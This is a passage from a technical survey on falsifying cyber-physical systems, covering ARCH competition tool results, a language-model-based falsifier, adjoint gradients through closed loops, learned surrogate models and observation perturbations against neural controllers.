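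The competition has two input formats. In the free format, each team chooses how to build its signals. In the fixed format, signals are piecewise constant with a set number of pieces. The table gives fixed-format results for five requirements, with random sampling for comparison. Each cell shows the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those attempts.

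| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (31) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
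| The gap between the last two of five cars reaches 15 in every 30-second window | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (1) |
| A nested condition linking the first and last gaps in the chain | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |

Random sampling does well on many of these problems. It falsified the third-gear requirement after 1.5 simulations on average, compared with 13 for CRLFal. Most inputs violate this requirement, so a more sophisticated search can save few simulations. Random sampling also falsified the 15-gap requirement after about 12 simulations, while ForeSee never did. Success on an easy requirement is therefore weak evidence of a tool's quality.

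The tools differ more clearly on the hard requirements. Random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA never broke the speed limit. Another requirement for the chain of cars is a gap of 8 that lasts five seconds, at some point in every 30-second window. Random sampling and ARIsTEO never broke it, ATheNA broke it once, and CRLFal broke it in eight attempts, after about 44 simulations on average. CRLFal's team also limited each attempt to 100 simulations, far below the competition's 1,500.

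The mean simulation counts can mislead because they leave out failed attempts. On a requirement that all the gaps in the chain stay above 7.5, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations and random sampling averaged 397. But ATheNA succeeded three times, while random sampling succeeded six times. If each failed attempt used its full 1,500 simulations, ATheNA needed about 3,500 simulations per counterexample and random sampling needed about 1,400.

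Simulation counts also leave out human work. ATheNA's team studied the inner workings of each model to write the extra scores, and FlexiFal's team set some parameters by trial and error. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it used a single budget of 1,500 simulations for all ten of the car's requirements. Several teams submitted only partial results. Khandait and colleagues named no winner because no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others. They advise engineers to choose a tool that suits their problem.

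### How the input format changes the difficulty

For the same car, a requirement can be easy to falsify with one input format and hard with the other. With free-format inputs, random sampling falsified the first-gear requirement in only one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. With fixed-format inputs, it succeeded in all ten, after about 20 simulations on average. The second-gear requirement was harder to falsify with the fixed format, taking 74 simulations instead of 4. The fixed format lets the throttle jump every five seconds, while free-format signals can change smoothly. Sudden jumps probably make some quick gear changes more common and others rarer.

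The fixed input format affects tools differently. On the fourth-gear requirement, it raised random sampling's successes from three in ten to ten in ten, but in FReaK's 2025 results it raised the number of simulations needed from 2.4 to 103. Anyone who calls a requirement "hard to falsify" therefore needs to state the input format and the search method. A tool's rank in one format also doesn't carry over to the other.

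### LLM-Falsifier

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues developed LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model to propose each input. The prompt gives the formula, the signals' names and ranges, and the ten most recent tests. For each test, it lists the inputs, the robustness value, the outputs at several times, and the critical time with the signal values then. The model returns one new list of numbers, and the simulator runs with those numbers as input.

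The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on 21 free-format requirements, with ten attempts each. To limit costs, the authors capped each attempt at 100 simulations instead of 1,500. They ranked tools by the number of successful attempts and then by the mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements against the 2025 competition entries, including two ties. On six of those 14, the first simulation produced a counterexample in all ten attempts.

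FReaK was the strongest competitor on 20 of the 21 requirements, and some of the margins were narrow. LLM-Falsifier needed 4.8 simulations against FReaK's 5.9 on one engine-speed requirement, but 9 against 110 on the requirement about all the gaps in the chain. The comparison with random sampling is weaker than it looks, because Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling as having no successes on the F-16 and one magnet requirement, but according to Khandait, nobody had tested it on those two in the free format. Both are among the six first-attempt results.

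### What the signal names contribute

The authors tested four versions of the prompt with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, to find out which parts matter. The first contains only numbered inputs and their scores. The second adds the signal names and the formula, the third adds output values, and the fourth adds the critical time. The table uses the same format as before.

| Requirement | Numbers and scores | With names and formula | With output values | With critical time |
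|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed limit of 120 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| Car: low engine speed implies speed below 50 | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| Car: first gear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five cars: nested gap condition | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| F-16: altitude stays above zero | 10 (3.3) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (1.9) | 10 (3.2) |

For the speed limit, the names and formula account for nearly all the improvement. For the engine-speed requirement, most of the improvement comes from the output values, which show the effects of the model's earlier inputs. The F-16 results hardly change. Results for the nested gap condition get worse when the prompt includes names, perhaps because the model then relies on a plausible but wrong prediction of how the cars will behave.

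The second version adds the names and the formula together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A prompt with the formula but meaningless names, or with the labels for throttle and brake swapped, would test more directly how much the model relies on the names.

### Search or prior knowledge?

A success on the first simulation can't come from search within that attempt, because the model has no scores to learn from yet. An open-weight model, also tested, produced this reasoning for the speed limit: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." This reasoning applies ordinary knowledge about cars to a correctly read formula.

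Knowledge of physics is only part of the explanation. Full throttle with no brake is a corner of the ten-dimensional box, meaning that every number is at one end of its range. The box has 1,024 corners, so a program with no information about cars could find this counterexample by trying them all within the competition's budget. FalCAuN, which allows only a few throttle and brake values, broke the speed limit in all ten free-format attempts, after 448 simulations. Random sampling almost never lands near a corner. Even with unnamed inputs, GPT-5 nano succeeded nine times out of ten, possibly because it tends to try round or extreme numbers.

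ATheNA's handwritten score for the speed limit encodes the same advice, high throttle and low brake, yet ATheNA failed in all twenty attempts across the two formats. The score was not enough because the search approached that corner of the input space in small random steps, whereas the language model could go there at once.

Some of the language model's advantage may also come from memory. The automatic car has been a public benchmark for about a decade, and the competition reports describe inputs that tend to break its requirements. The model could have seen this material in training. Tests on a new, unpublished system would show how much of the advantage remains.

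The engine-speed requirements give better evidence of search. The input has to make the car fast early on while keeping the engine below 3,000 rpm, so full throttle doesn't work. The models needed several simulations and improved when the prompt included more feedback. LLM-Falsifier probably starts from a good guess based on prior knowledge and can then refine it, but its most striking results seem to come from the initial guess.

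### Where LLM-Falsifier fails

With the GPT-5 models, the tool never broke the first-gear or fourth-gear requirement. With the open-weight model, it broke the fourth-gear requirement in one of ten attempts and never broke the first-gear requirement. The robustness value gives little guidance on gear requirements, and the prompt leaves out how engine speed determines the gear. The cap of 100 simulations may also matter, since random sampling needed more than 900 in its few successful attempts. In the fixed format, GLLMPro broke both requirements every time, but so did random sampling, with fewer simulations.

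The cap does not explain LLM-Falsifier's poor result on the levitating magnet, where a neural network controls the magnet's position and the tester chooses the reference position it should follow. LLM-Falsifier broke the main requirement in one attempt out of ten, after 97 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after about 39. The words "reference" and "position" don't indicate which sequence of changes will make the controller fail, and the model's guesses were worse than random sampling. LLM-Falsifier also failed on a variant with a wider error tolerance and on the steam condenser, although FReaK broke both in every attempt.

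Using fewer simulations doesn't always save time or money. On the automatic car, each step with GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds, so an unsuccessful attempt of 100 steps would take more than two hours. Random sampling can finish its 1,500 runs in 25 minutes if each simulation takes one second. The language model is a better choice when each simulation takes hours, or when the signals have familiar meanings and its first guess is likely to be good.

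### What neural controllers change

Replacing a conventional controller with a neural network does not change the loop of proposing, simulating and scoring, because the network is part of the simulator. But it can change how the robustness value varies with the input, and therefore which search method works.

Song and colleagues trained neural controllers by reinforcement learning for nine industrial systems, including cruise control, lane keeping and a chemical reactor, and compared them with the original controllers. They ran each of four search methods 30 times on each safety requirement, with up to 300 simulations per run. For one neural controller of an engine's fuel supply, a method that moves and reshapes a small set of test points found a violation in all 30 runs, after about seven simulations, while simulated annealing found none. With the original controller, the first method found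 no violations and simulated annealing found one in nine runs.

The results support a narrower claim than the authors' conclusion that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for neural controllers. No method falsified any neural controller for the chemical reactor or the water tank, but those controllers may have met the requirement for all admissible inputs. For automatic parking, every method falsified the neural controllers with the first simulation and never falsified the original. The fuel-supply case is stronger evidence because a violation certainly existed and some methods missed it every time. But the same was true of the original fuel controller, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks.

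When the controller is a neural network, a tester can also observe the network's internal activity. The robustness value depends only on the system's outputs, and two inputs with the same value may produce quite different activity inside the network. *FalsifAI* (2023) uses eight coverage criteria to measure how much of the network's behaviour the tests have explored. Because the network runs at every control step, the criteria take time into account, for instance by recording whether a neuron becomes active, whether it stays active for a given period and how its activity changes between steps. The search still minimises the robustness value, but it gives priority to inputs that increase coverage, which can draw it away from a region where many inputs produce nearly identical behaviour. The method requires access to the network's internal activity, unlike a purely black-box tool, and high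 coverage does not mean that the controller is safe.

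## Gradients through the closed loop

A black-box search gets one number from each simulation, the robustness value. If the tester can also obtain derivatives, the same run shows how a small change in each input at each step would affect that value. For a signal with 1,000 steps, the gradient has 1,000 entries, and a descent method can use it to adjust all the signal's values together.

### The controller's gradient and the loop's gradient

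PGD and similar attacks on a single network use the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. For a controller, this derivative shows how a small observation error changes the command at that step, but not whether the changed command brings the system closer to a violation. If an error weakens a car's braking 40 metres from a stop sign, the car reaches the 30-metre mark sooner and faster. The controller may then brake harder and remove most of the error's effect before the car reaches the sign.

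The derivative of the robustness value includes those later responses. Suppose that the value of a run is $h(x_{t^*})$, where $t^*$ is the critical time and $h$ is the margin of the predicate that decides the value. In the loop $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$ with $u_t = \pi(x_t + \delta_t)$, small changes in the state and the perturbation at step $t$ change the next state by

$$dx_{t+1} = A_t\,dx_t + B_t\,d\delta_t, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\pi', \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\pi'.$$

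Here $\pi'$ is the derivative of the controller, which an attack on a single network also uses. In $A_t$, the first term is the plant's response to a changed state, and the second is the controller's reaction to that change. $B_t$ describes how an observation error affects the plant through the command.

Now write $\lambda_t$ for the derivative of the robustness value with respect to the state at step $t$. At the critical time it is simply the gradient of the margin, $\lambda_{t^*} = \nabla h(x_{t^*})$. At any earlier step, the state affects the value only through the next state, so the chain rule gives

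$$\lambda_t = A_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \delta_t} = B_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial x_0} = \lambda_0.$$

Control engineers call $\lambda$ the adjoint or co-state. A program runs the simulation forwards, stores the states, finds the critical time and applies the recursion backwards to step 0. One backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every perturbation, whereas estimating the derivatives by changing one number at a time takes an extra simulation for each number. For an external input, $\partial f/\partial w$ replaces $B_t$. The derivative with respect to any perturbation or input after the critical time is zero.

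Backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent neural networks, uses the same recursion. A recurrent network applies one function repeatedly and passes its internal state from step to step. A closed loop does the same, but its repeated function includes the plant as well as the network. In falsification, the tester keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the inputs, rather than with respect to the weights as in training.

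### Three steps by hand

Take the one-number system from the first section with a gain of $k = 1.6$ and a start at $x_0 = 0$. The closed loop is

$$x_{t+1} = -0.5\,x_t - 1.6\,\delta_t,$$

so $A = -0.5$ and $B = -1.6$ at every step. To differentiate $x_3$, start with $\lambda_3 = 1$ and multiply by $-0.5$ for each step back.

| Step $t$ | $\lambda_{t+1}$ | Derivative of the command $u_t$ with respect to $\delta_t$ | Derivative of $x_3$ with respect to $\delta_t$ |
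|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Substituting the equation into itself three times confirms the last column:

$$x_3 = -0.4\,\delta_0 + 0.8\,\delta_1 - 1.6\,\delta_2.$$

If each perturbation is at most $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the largest possible $x_3$ is $(0.4 + 0.8 + 1.6)\,\varepsilon = 2.8\,\varepsilon$, reached when the perturbations have signs minus, plus, minus. The controller's derivative is −1.6 at every step. An attacker who uses only this derivative to maximize each command chooses $-\varepsilon$ every time and reaches just $1.2\,\varepsilon$. This loop overshoots, so each deviation changes sign at the next step, and consecutive pushes in the same direction partly cancel.

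When $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x$ must stay at or below 0.2 for these three steps, only the alternating perturbation violates the requirement. It produces the states 0.16, −0.24 and 0.28, exceeding the limit by 0.08. The constant perturbation of −0.1 produces 0.16, 0.08 and 0.12, which meets the requirement with a margin of 0.04.

At a gain of 0.6, the loop halves each deviation without changing its sign. The three derivatives are then −0.15, −0.3 and −0.6, so a constant perturbation is the worst. The controller's derivative, −0.6 at each step, is not enough to distinguish this case from the overshooting one, because the sign pattern depends on both the plant and the controller.

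### The steam condenser

Yaghoubi and Fainekos applied the backward recursion in continuous time to simulated systems with neural controllers. They varied the external input, not the observations.

Their method avoids differentiating the minima and maxima in the robustness value. After each simulation, the falsification tool S-TaLiRo reports the critical time and a critical point $z_*$, the nearest state at which the deciding predicate would reach its limit. For example, if the condenser's pressure comes closest to its upper limit of 87.5 at 33 seconds, the critical time is 33 seconds and the critical point is a state with a pressure of 87.5. The method then reduces half the squared distance between the state at the critical time and the critical point. For nearby trajectories, this distance is an upper bound on the robustness value, so reducing it pushes the robustness value down.

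The derivatives come from linearisations that Simulink computes at sample times along the trajectory. Interpolating between them gives matrices $A(t)$ and $B(t)$ for every moment, and the recursion becomes a differential equation that a solver integrates backwards from the critical time:

$$\dot\lambda = -A(t)^{\top}\lambda, \qquad \lambda(t^*) = x(t^*) - z_*, \qquad \Delta w(t) = -h\,B(t)^{\top}\lambda(t).$$

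Here $h$ is a step size. The algorithm adds $\Delta w$ to the input, clips the result to the allowed range and simulates again. If the robustness value has fallen, it computes new linearisations and takes a larger step. If not, it returns to the previous input and tries a smaller step. The controller's internal memory has no target value, so its entries in $\lambda$ are zero at the critical time. They become non-zero at earlier times because the memory affects later commands.

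Gradient descent from a zero input found a violation in a two-state nonlinear system with a five-layer controller, without any other search. One signal had to settle below 0.1 within seven seconds of rising through zero, and it failed to do so by less than a millionth. A violation that small could disappear with a different numerical solver.

The condenser was harder to falsify. Its model has five states, and its recurrent controller adds six more. Starting from a constant steam flow of 4, descent lowered the robustness value from 0.206 to 0.0003. Starts at 3.99 and 4.01, the two ends of the allowed range, gave almost the same final values. None of the three runs crossed zero. Yaghoubi and Fainekos take this as a reason to combine descent with a global search. The quantity they minimise may also have contributed to the failure. It reaches its lowest value when the trajectory touches the limit,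 so minimising it does not push the trajectory past the limit, and its gradient shrinks as the trajectory gets closer.

In the main experiment, random sampling and simulated annealing each ran 50 times with descent and 50 times without, and each run was stopped after 60 seconds. In the versions with descent, descent began after random sampling had failed to improve 50 times in a row, or after annealing had failed to improve 30 times in a row.

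| | Random sampling | Simulated annealing | Random sampling with descent | Annealing with descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a violation | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Mean lowest robustness value | 0.0843 | 0.0503 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |
| Mean simulations | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |
| Mean time in seconds | over 60 | over 60 | 15.8 | 13.1 |

The simulation counts exclude linearisation, but the times include it. A simulation took about 0.1 seconds in the plain searches and about 0.2 seconds, linearisation included, in the combined searches. Even so, the combined searches finished in about a quarter of the time that the plain searches spent without success.

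However, the experiment changed both the search method and how the signals were represented. S-TaLiRo's random sampling and annealing build signals from control points, while gradient descent can change the steam flow at every time step. Some of descent's advantage may come from this extra freedom rather than from the gradient. Random sampling over equally detailed signals would separate the two effects, but it would probably do badly because a random signal rarely has the right sign at every step.

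### What later tools did with the same problem

In the 2025 ARCH competition, according to Khandait, FReaK falsified the condenser's requirement in all ten free-format attempts, using a mean of 45 simulations and a median of 29. The other tools with a result on the problem found no violation. These included ATheNA, whose handwritten score favoured large swings in the steam flow from 29.5 seconds on, and FalCAuN, which tried only flows of 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01.

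FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of that year's entries falsified the condenser. The report by Khandait and colleagues also includes a Part-X estimate of how rare violations are, with a 95% upper bound of 0.0027% on the share of violating inputs in the fixed format of 20 constant pieces. If the share is no larger than that, 1,500 random simulations have at most a 4% chance of finding a violation.

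Both methods that have falsified the requirement use linear approximations of the closed-loop dynamics. Yaghoubi and Fainekos derive theirs from the model, and FReaK learns its own from simulation data. This fits the idea that falsifying the condenser requirement takes a coordinated sequence of small changes, which a search can plan with a model of the dynamics but not with a score alone. Two successes on one benchmark are weak evidence for this, though, and nobody has run the gradient method under the competition's rules.

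### Smoothing the minimum

The recursion above follows a single critical time, which can trap a descent method. In the three-step example with no perturbation, $x$ is zero throughout and all three margins are 0.2. Suppose the tool breaks the tie by choosing step 1. Only $\delta_0$ affects $x_1$, so descent lowers $\delta_0$ to its limit of −0.1. The states are now 0.16, −0.08 and 0.04, and step 1 is the only critical time. The derivatives with respect to $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are zero and $\delta_0$ is at its limit, so the search stops at a margin of 0.04. Changing $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ as well would give the violation found earlier.

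A smooth minimum lets every step contribute. The usual formula is

$$\min(a_1, \dots, a_m) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\beta a_i},$$

where the sharpness $\beta$ controls how closely the result follows the true minimum. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of all the margins, with most of the weight on the smallest. At the point where the search got stuck, the margins are 0.04, 0.28 and 0.16. With $\beta = 10$, their weights are about 0.72, 0.07 and 0.22. The derivative with respect to $\delta_1$ is now −0.07 and with respect to $\delta_2$ +0.35, so descent raises $\delta_1$ and lowers $\delta_2$. Moving each perturbation to its limit in that direction produces the alternating pattern and the violation.

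The price is an error in the value itself. If two margins are both 0.05, the true minimum is 0.05 and the requirement holds. At a sharpness of 10, the formula gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\log\big(2e^{-0.5}\big) = 0.05 - \tfrac{\log 2}{10} \approx -0.019,$$

which looks like a violation. At a sharpness of 100 the result is 0.043, which has the right sign. In general, the smooth minimum of $m$ margins can be too low by as much as $\log(m)/\beta$. The competition samples the car's speed every hundredth of a second, so a 20-second requirement has about 2,000 margins. At a sharpness of 10, the error could reach 0.76, almost twice the margin of 0.4 by which the safe run in the speed-limit example passed.

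The matching formula for the maximum overestimates it. If a requirement needs at least one of two conditions and both fail by 0.05, the smooth maximum is +0.019, so a violation looks like a pass. A tool therefore has to rescore its runs with the exact minimum and maximum before it reports a verdict, which takes little compute because the simulation is already done. Raising the sharpness reduces both errors, but it also concentrates the weights on one margin and brings back the original problem.

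### Getting derivatives when the simulator has none

A differentiable simulator is the most direct source of derivatives. It applies the chain rule to every arithmetic operation, which gives $A_t$ and $B_t$ at each time step. The derivatives are exact for the simulated model, apart from rounding, but the program has to store or recompute the intermediate results of the whole run. Many engineers have only a compiled model or a test rig that returns outputs, so they have to learn a differentiable model from the data.

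Goyal and Duggirala's *NeuralExplorer* trains a network to predict the inverse sensitivity, which is the change in the starting state needed to shift the state at time $t$ by a chosen amount. In the one-number system with a gain of 1.6, a change in $x_0$ is multiplied by $-0.125$ after three steps, so the inverse sensitivity for a shift of $v$ in $x_3$ is $-8v$. To raise $x_3$ by 0.1, the tester lowers $x_0$ by 0.8. For a nonlinear system, the factor depends on the state, so a network has to learn it.

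The training data need no derivatives. Each example pairs the difference between two simulations' states at time $t$ with the difference between their initial states. Fifty simulations give 1,225 pairs, each with an example at every time step. To reach a target state, the method runs a simulation, uses the network to predict how to shift the initial state to close the remaining gap, and simulates again. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, five rounds reduced the gap to between 2% and 13% of its original size, depending on the target. For a small car on a hill, five rounds closed about 90% of the gap even though the network's mean relative error was 0.7. A rough direction can be enough because each new simulation corrects the last prediction.

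In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala refine the idea by learning only the direction of the shift, and only for small shifts. The method can take several predicted steps before checking them with a real simulation. They prove that if the prediction error is small and trajectories neither spread nor converge too strongly, the gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each simulation. On one system, removing a tenth of the gap each time should have taken 44 simulations to reach the tolerance, and the method took 41.

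They then compared NExG with S-TaLiRo on 20 systems with neural controllers. On each system, the tester chose the starting state and tried to reach an unsafe region. NExG's advantage grew with the number of state variables. On a two-variable system, NExG needed 3 simulations on average and S-TaLiRo needed 12. On an adaptive cruise control system with six variables, NExG averaged 15 simulations and its average result was slightly below zero, which is unsafe, while S-TaLiRo used all 150 simulations it was allowed and its average result was still safe. NExG's average result stayed above zero on three of the 20 systems.

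These counts omit the training data. Before its first search, NExG needed 440 simulations for each system, more than S-TaLiRo's entire budget, plus about ten minutes of training. The method is worthwhile when a designer wants to examine many targets on the same system, because the trained network doesn't depend on the requirement. So far, NExG handles only starting states, not disturbances that vary during the run, such as the condenser's steam flow.

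NNFal, the neural half of the FlexiFal tool, replaces the whole closed loop with one feed-forward network. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes a network that takes the starting state, the input signal and a time, and predicts the state at that time. PGD or a neural network verifier can then search directly for inputs to the network that make the predicted state unsafe. Each prediction takes one pass through the network, so there is no recursion through time to differentiate, but the network has to learn to predict the result of the entire run in a single step.

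The copy may be wrong, so NNFal runs each candidate on the real system. If the real run is safe, NNFal excludes that candidate and searches again. Each exclusion removes only one point from a continuous range, and a neighbouring point may be just as misleading. On one oscillator problem, PGD needed up to five exclusions and the verifier up to nine.

NNFal falsified 14 of 37 test problems, and FlexiFal's decision-tree method falsified 33. Part of the gap arises because NNFal can only handle requirements about reaching an unsafe region, and 13 of the problems had more complex requirements. On the 24 problems that both could attempt, NNFal falsified 14 and the decision tree 23. Training a network for the automatic car took four hours and ten million data points. That network gave the only success on the speed limit of 120, where the decision tree ran out of time, but PGD found the violation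 in just one of ten attempts.

The verifier Nnenum was faster than PGD on most of the problems that both solved. But on two navigation problems where fewer than one in a thousand random runs was unsafe, Nnenum timed out, while PGD succeeded in five of ten attempts on one and seven of ten on the other.

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) trains a network to predict the state's rate of change instead of where the state ends up. A standard solver then turns these predictions into a trajectory. This kind of model is called a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). A second program searches for a short formula, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines, that reproduces the network's predictions. The formula is somewhat less accurate than the network, but it has exact derivatives and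 is much easier for an optimiser to handle.

The optimiser chooses the input at every time step to minimise a smoothed robustness value, with the learned formula as a constraint. The method then runs the real system with these inputs. If the requirement holds, it adds the new run to the data and retrains from scratch.

Kötz and colleagues tested this method on the competition's levitating magnet, allowing up to ten runs of the real system per attempt. It found a violation of the main requirement in all ten attempts, after 3 runs on average, and of the version with a wider tolerance in all ten, after 2.4. In the 2024 competition, FReaK needed 2 runs for the main requirement and 31 for the wider-tolerance version, with free-format inputs. The method violated a third requirement in six of ten attempts. In one example, the optimiser predicted a robustness value of −2.13 and the real system gave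 −2.01, so the learned formula was accurate there. When an attempt took more than one round, it was usually because the optimiser had failed to converge.

The comparison with other tools is less favourable than it looks. The magnet has to settle within two seconds of leaving its tolerance band, and the method's counterexamples change the reference position so often that it never can. Competition rules forbid such rapid changes. Khandait and colleagues state that free-format inputs must have at least three time units between jumps, and the fixed format allows only three constant pieces. The counterexamples are still informative about the magnet if the tester considers rapid changes admissible. Otherwise, the tester would need to add the spacing rule to the optimisation and run it again.

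The smoothing in this experiment was also heavy, with a sharpness of only 2. The main requirement covers 36 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, which gives about 180 margins. The smooth minimum could therefore be up to 2.6 below the true minimum, while the reference ranges only from 1 to 3. Without the check on the real system, a negative value from the optimiser would be weak evidence of a violation.

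### Where the gradient misleads

A correct derivative describes the effect of only very small changes, and in a closed loop these can be smaller than any change a tester would try. The recursion multiplies $\lambda$ by another matrix at each step back. In the three-step example, each multiplication halves $\lambda$, and over 20 steps the derivative of the last state with respect to the first perturbation is about 0.000003. This small value is accurate, because the effects of old errors die out in a stable loop. It becomes a problem when a larger early change would push the system over a threshold from which it doesn't recover, since the derivative doesn't reflect that possibility.

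Saturation has a similar effect. If a controller already commands full braking, a small observation error does not change the command. Then $\pi'$ and $B_t$ are zero, so the gradient with respect to that step's perturbation is also zero, even though a larger error might release the brakes.

Derivatives can also explode. At a gain of 2.3, the one-number loop multiplies each deviation by −1.2 at every step, which amounts to a factor of about 83 million over 100 steps. Physical limits stop deviations in a real plant from growing that much. If the state can't leave the range from −1 to 1, the derivative gives a wrong prediction for any change in the starting state above roughly a hundred-millionth. The same problem occurs in chaotic systems, where neighbouring trajectories keep separating even though the state stays in a bounded region. Goyal and colleagues warn that their method can fail badly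 on chaotic systems. NeuralExplorer closed most of the gap on two chaotic test systems, but in simulations of only 500 steps.

Mode switches break the assumption that a small change in input produces a small change in the trajectory. Suppose that the three-step system has a backup device that resets $x$ to zero whenever a step would take it below −0.2. The gradient at zero perturbation is unchanged, so following it still gives perturbations with signs minus, plus, minus. At the full size of 0.1, the second state would be −0.24, so the device resets it and $x_3$ reaches only 0.16, which satisfies the requirement. With perturbations of 0.075 in the same pattern, the second state is −0.18, the device stays off, and $x_3$ reaches 0.21, which violates the requirement. A search with small steps would find this violation, but jumping straight to the limits would miss it.

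Gear changes, emergency modes and the kinks in ReLU networks all create boundaries of this kind. Yaghoubi and Fainekos restrict their method to networks with smooth activation functions and suggest treating ReLU networks as systems that switch between modes. Kötz and colleagues chose the magnet partly because it has no mode switches, and they leave systems with mode switches to later work. The results for gradient methods therefore come mostly from smooth systems, which suit these methods best.

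Many robots and vehicles can't avoid physical contact, which changes the forces on them abruptly. The force between a car and a barrier is zero until they touch and then rises steeply. If a requirement limits the contact force, every run that misses the barrier has the same value and a gradient of zero, whether the car passed at ten metres or at ten centimetres. After contact, the derivative is very large and depends on the exact moment of impact. Rewriting the requirement in terms of the distance to the barrier gives the search a usable gradient before the collision, but the behaviour after the first impact remains hard to differentiate.

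## Perturbing what a neural controller observes

Most of the searches described so far vary a starting state or an external input, and the controller observes the resulting state accurately. A tester can instead perturb only the controller's observations, by choosing $\delta_t$ in $u_t = \pi(x_t + \delta_t)$. The usual limit is $\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no single number in the observation changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

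Most research on this problem concerns controllers trained by reinforcement learning, called policies. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of the next state and a reward at each step. The adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of false states that the controller may see when the true state is $s$. For example, a car might plan its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hit a wall. Changing the car's mass or the friction of the road is a different test, because it alters the plant.

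### What the bound stands for

The bound $\varepsilon$ can stand for sensor noise, for a deliberate attacker or for weather, and it fits each of them imperfectly.

For sensor noise, a tester can take $\varepsilon$ from the manufacturer's stated accuracy. But real errors seldom have a hard limit, so the bound leaves out the rare large ones. It also includes combinations of errors that a real sensor would hardly ever produce. Position and speed often come from the same estimator, and their errors tend to occur together, but under the norm bound each value can be wrong separately, in whichever direction does the most harm.

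A badly calibrated sensor is wrong by the same amount at every step, so a single constant describes its error better than a new $\delta_t$ at each step. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) treats such errors as system parameters, like mass and motor force. Its method looks for the smallest parameter change that makes the system violate an STL requirement. An inner search tries to falsify the system at given parameter values, and an outer search uses the resulting robustness values to look for smaller changes.

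An attacker who can write directly to the sensor channel has no reason to stay within $\varepsilon$ except to avoid detection. An attacker who works from outside is limited in which measurements they can change. For example, a false GPS signal shifts the measured position but not the speedometer reading. The bound can also allow changes that no attacker could deliver. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports that changing the pixels of video games by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 in many cases cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so the change disappears when the image is saved. When the total change across all pixels was limited instead, the best perturbation in the table-tennis game Pong was a fake ball below the real one, which anyone watching could see.

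Perturbations bounded by $\varepsilon$ represent weather worst. Fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, and these changes are correlated and last for many frames. A small $\varepsilon$ excludes fog, and an $\varepsilon$ large enough to include it also allows images that no camera would record. Varying the density of simulated fog would be a more sensible test.

The same numerical bound also means different things in different papers. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments on simulated robots apply it to rescaled observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to raw values in simulation. In that paper's physical robot experiment, the observation consists of 128 numbers that an encoder computes from the camera image, plus speed and turning rate. A change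 of 0.1 in one of the 128 numbers has no direct physical meaning. The experiment assumes that someone has already compromised the perception software, and the researchers did not try to deceive the camera.

### Changing the current command

Huang and colleagues were the first to attack trained policies by perturbing their observations. They applied the fast gradient sign method to each frame separately. Game frames have no labels for the correct action, so they used the policy's own preferred action as the label and perturbed the frame to make that action less likely. The attack worked on four Atari games and on policies from three training algorithms. It also worked, less strongly, when they computed the perturbation on a different policy trained for the same game.

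For controllers with continuous commands, Zhang and colleagues stated the corresponding objective in 2020:

$$\max_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big(\pi(x_t+\delta_t)-\pi(x_t)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\pi(x_t+\delta_t)-\pi(x_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the average command, and $\Sigma$ describes the random variation that the policy adds to it. The computation takes several gradient steps at each time step and needs only the controller's derivatives. It can't start from $\delta_t = 0$, where the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so the search adds some randomness.

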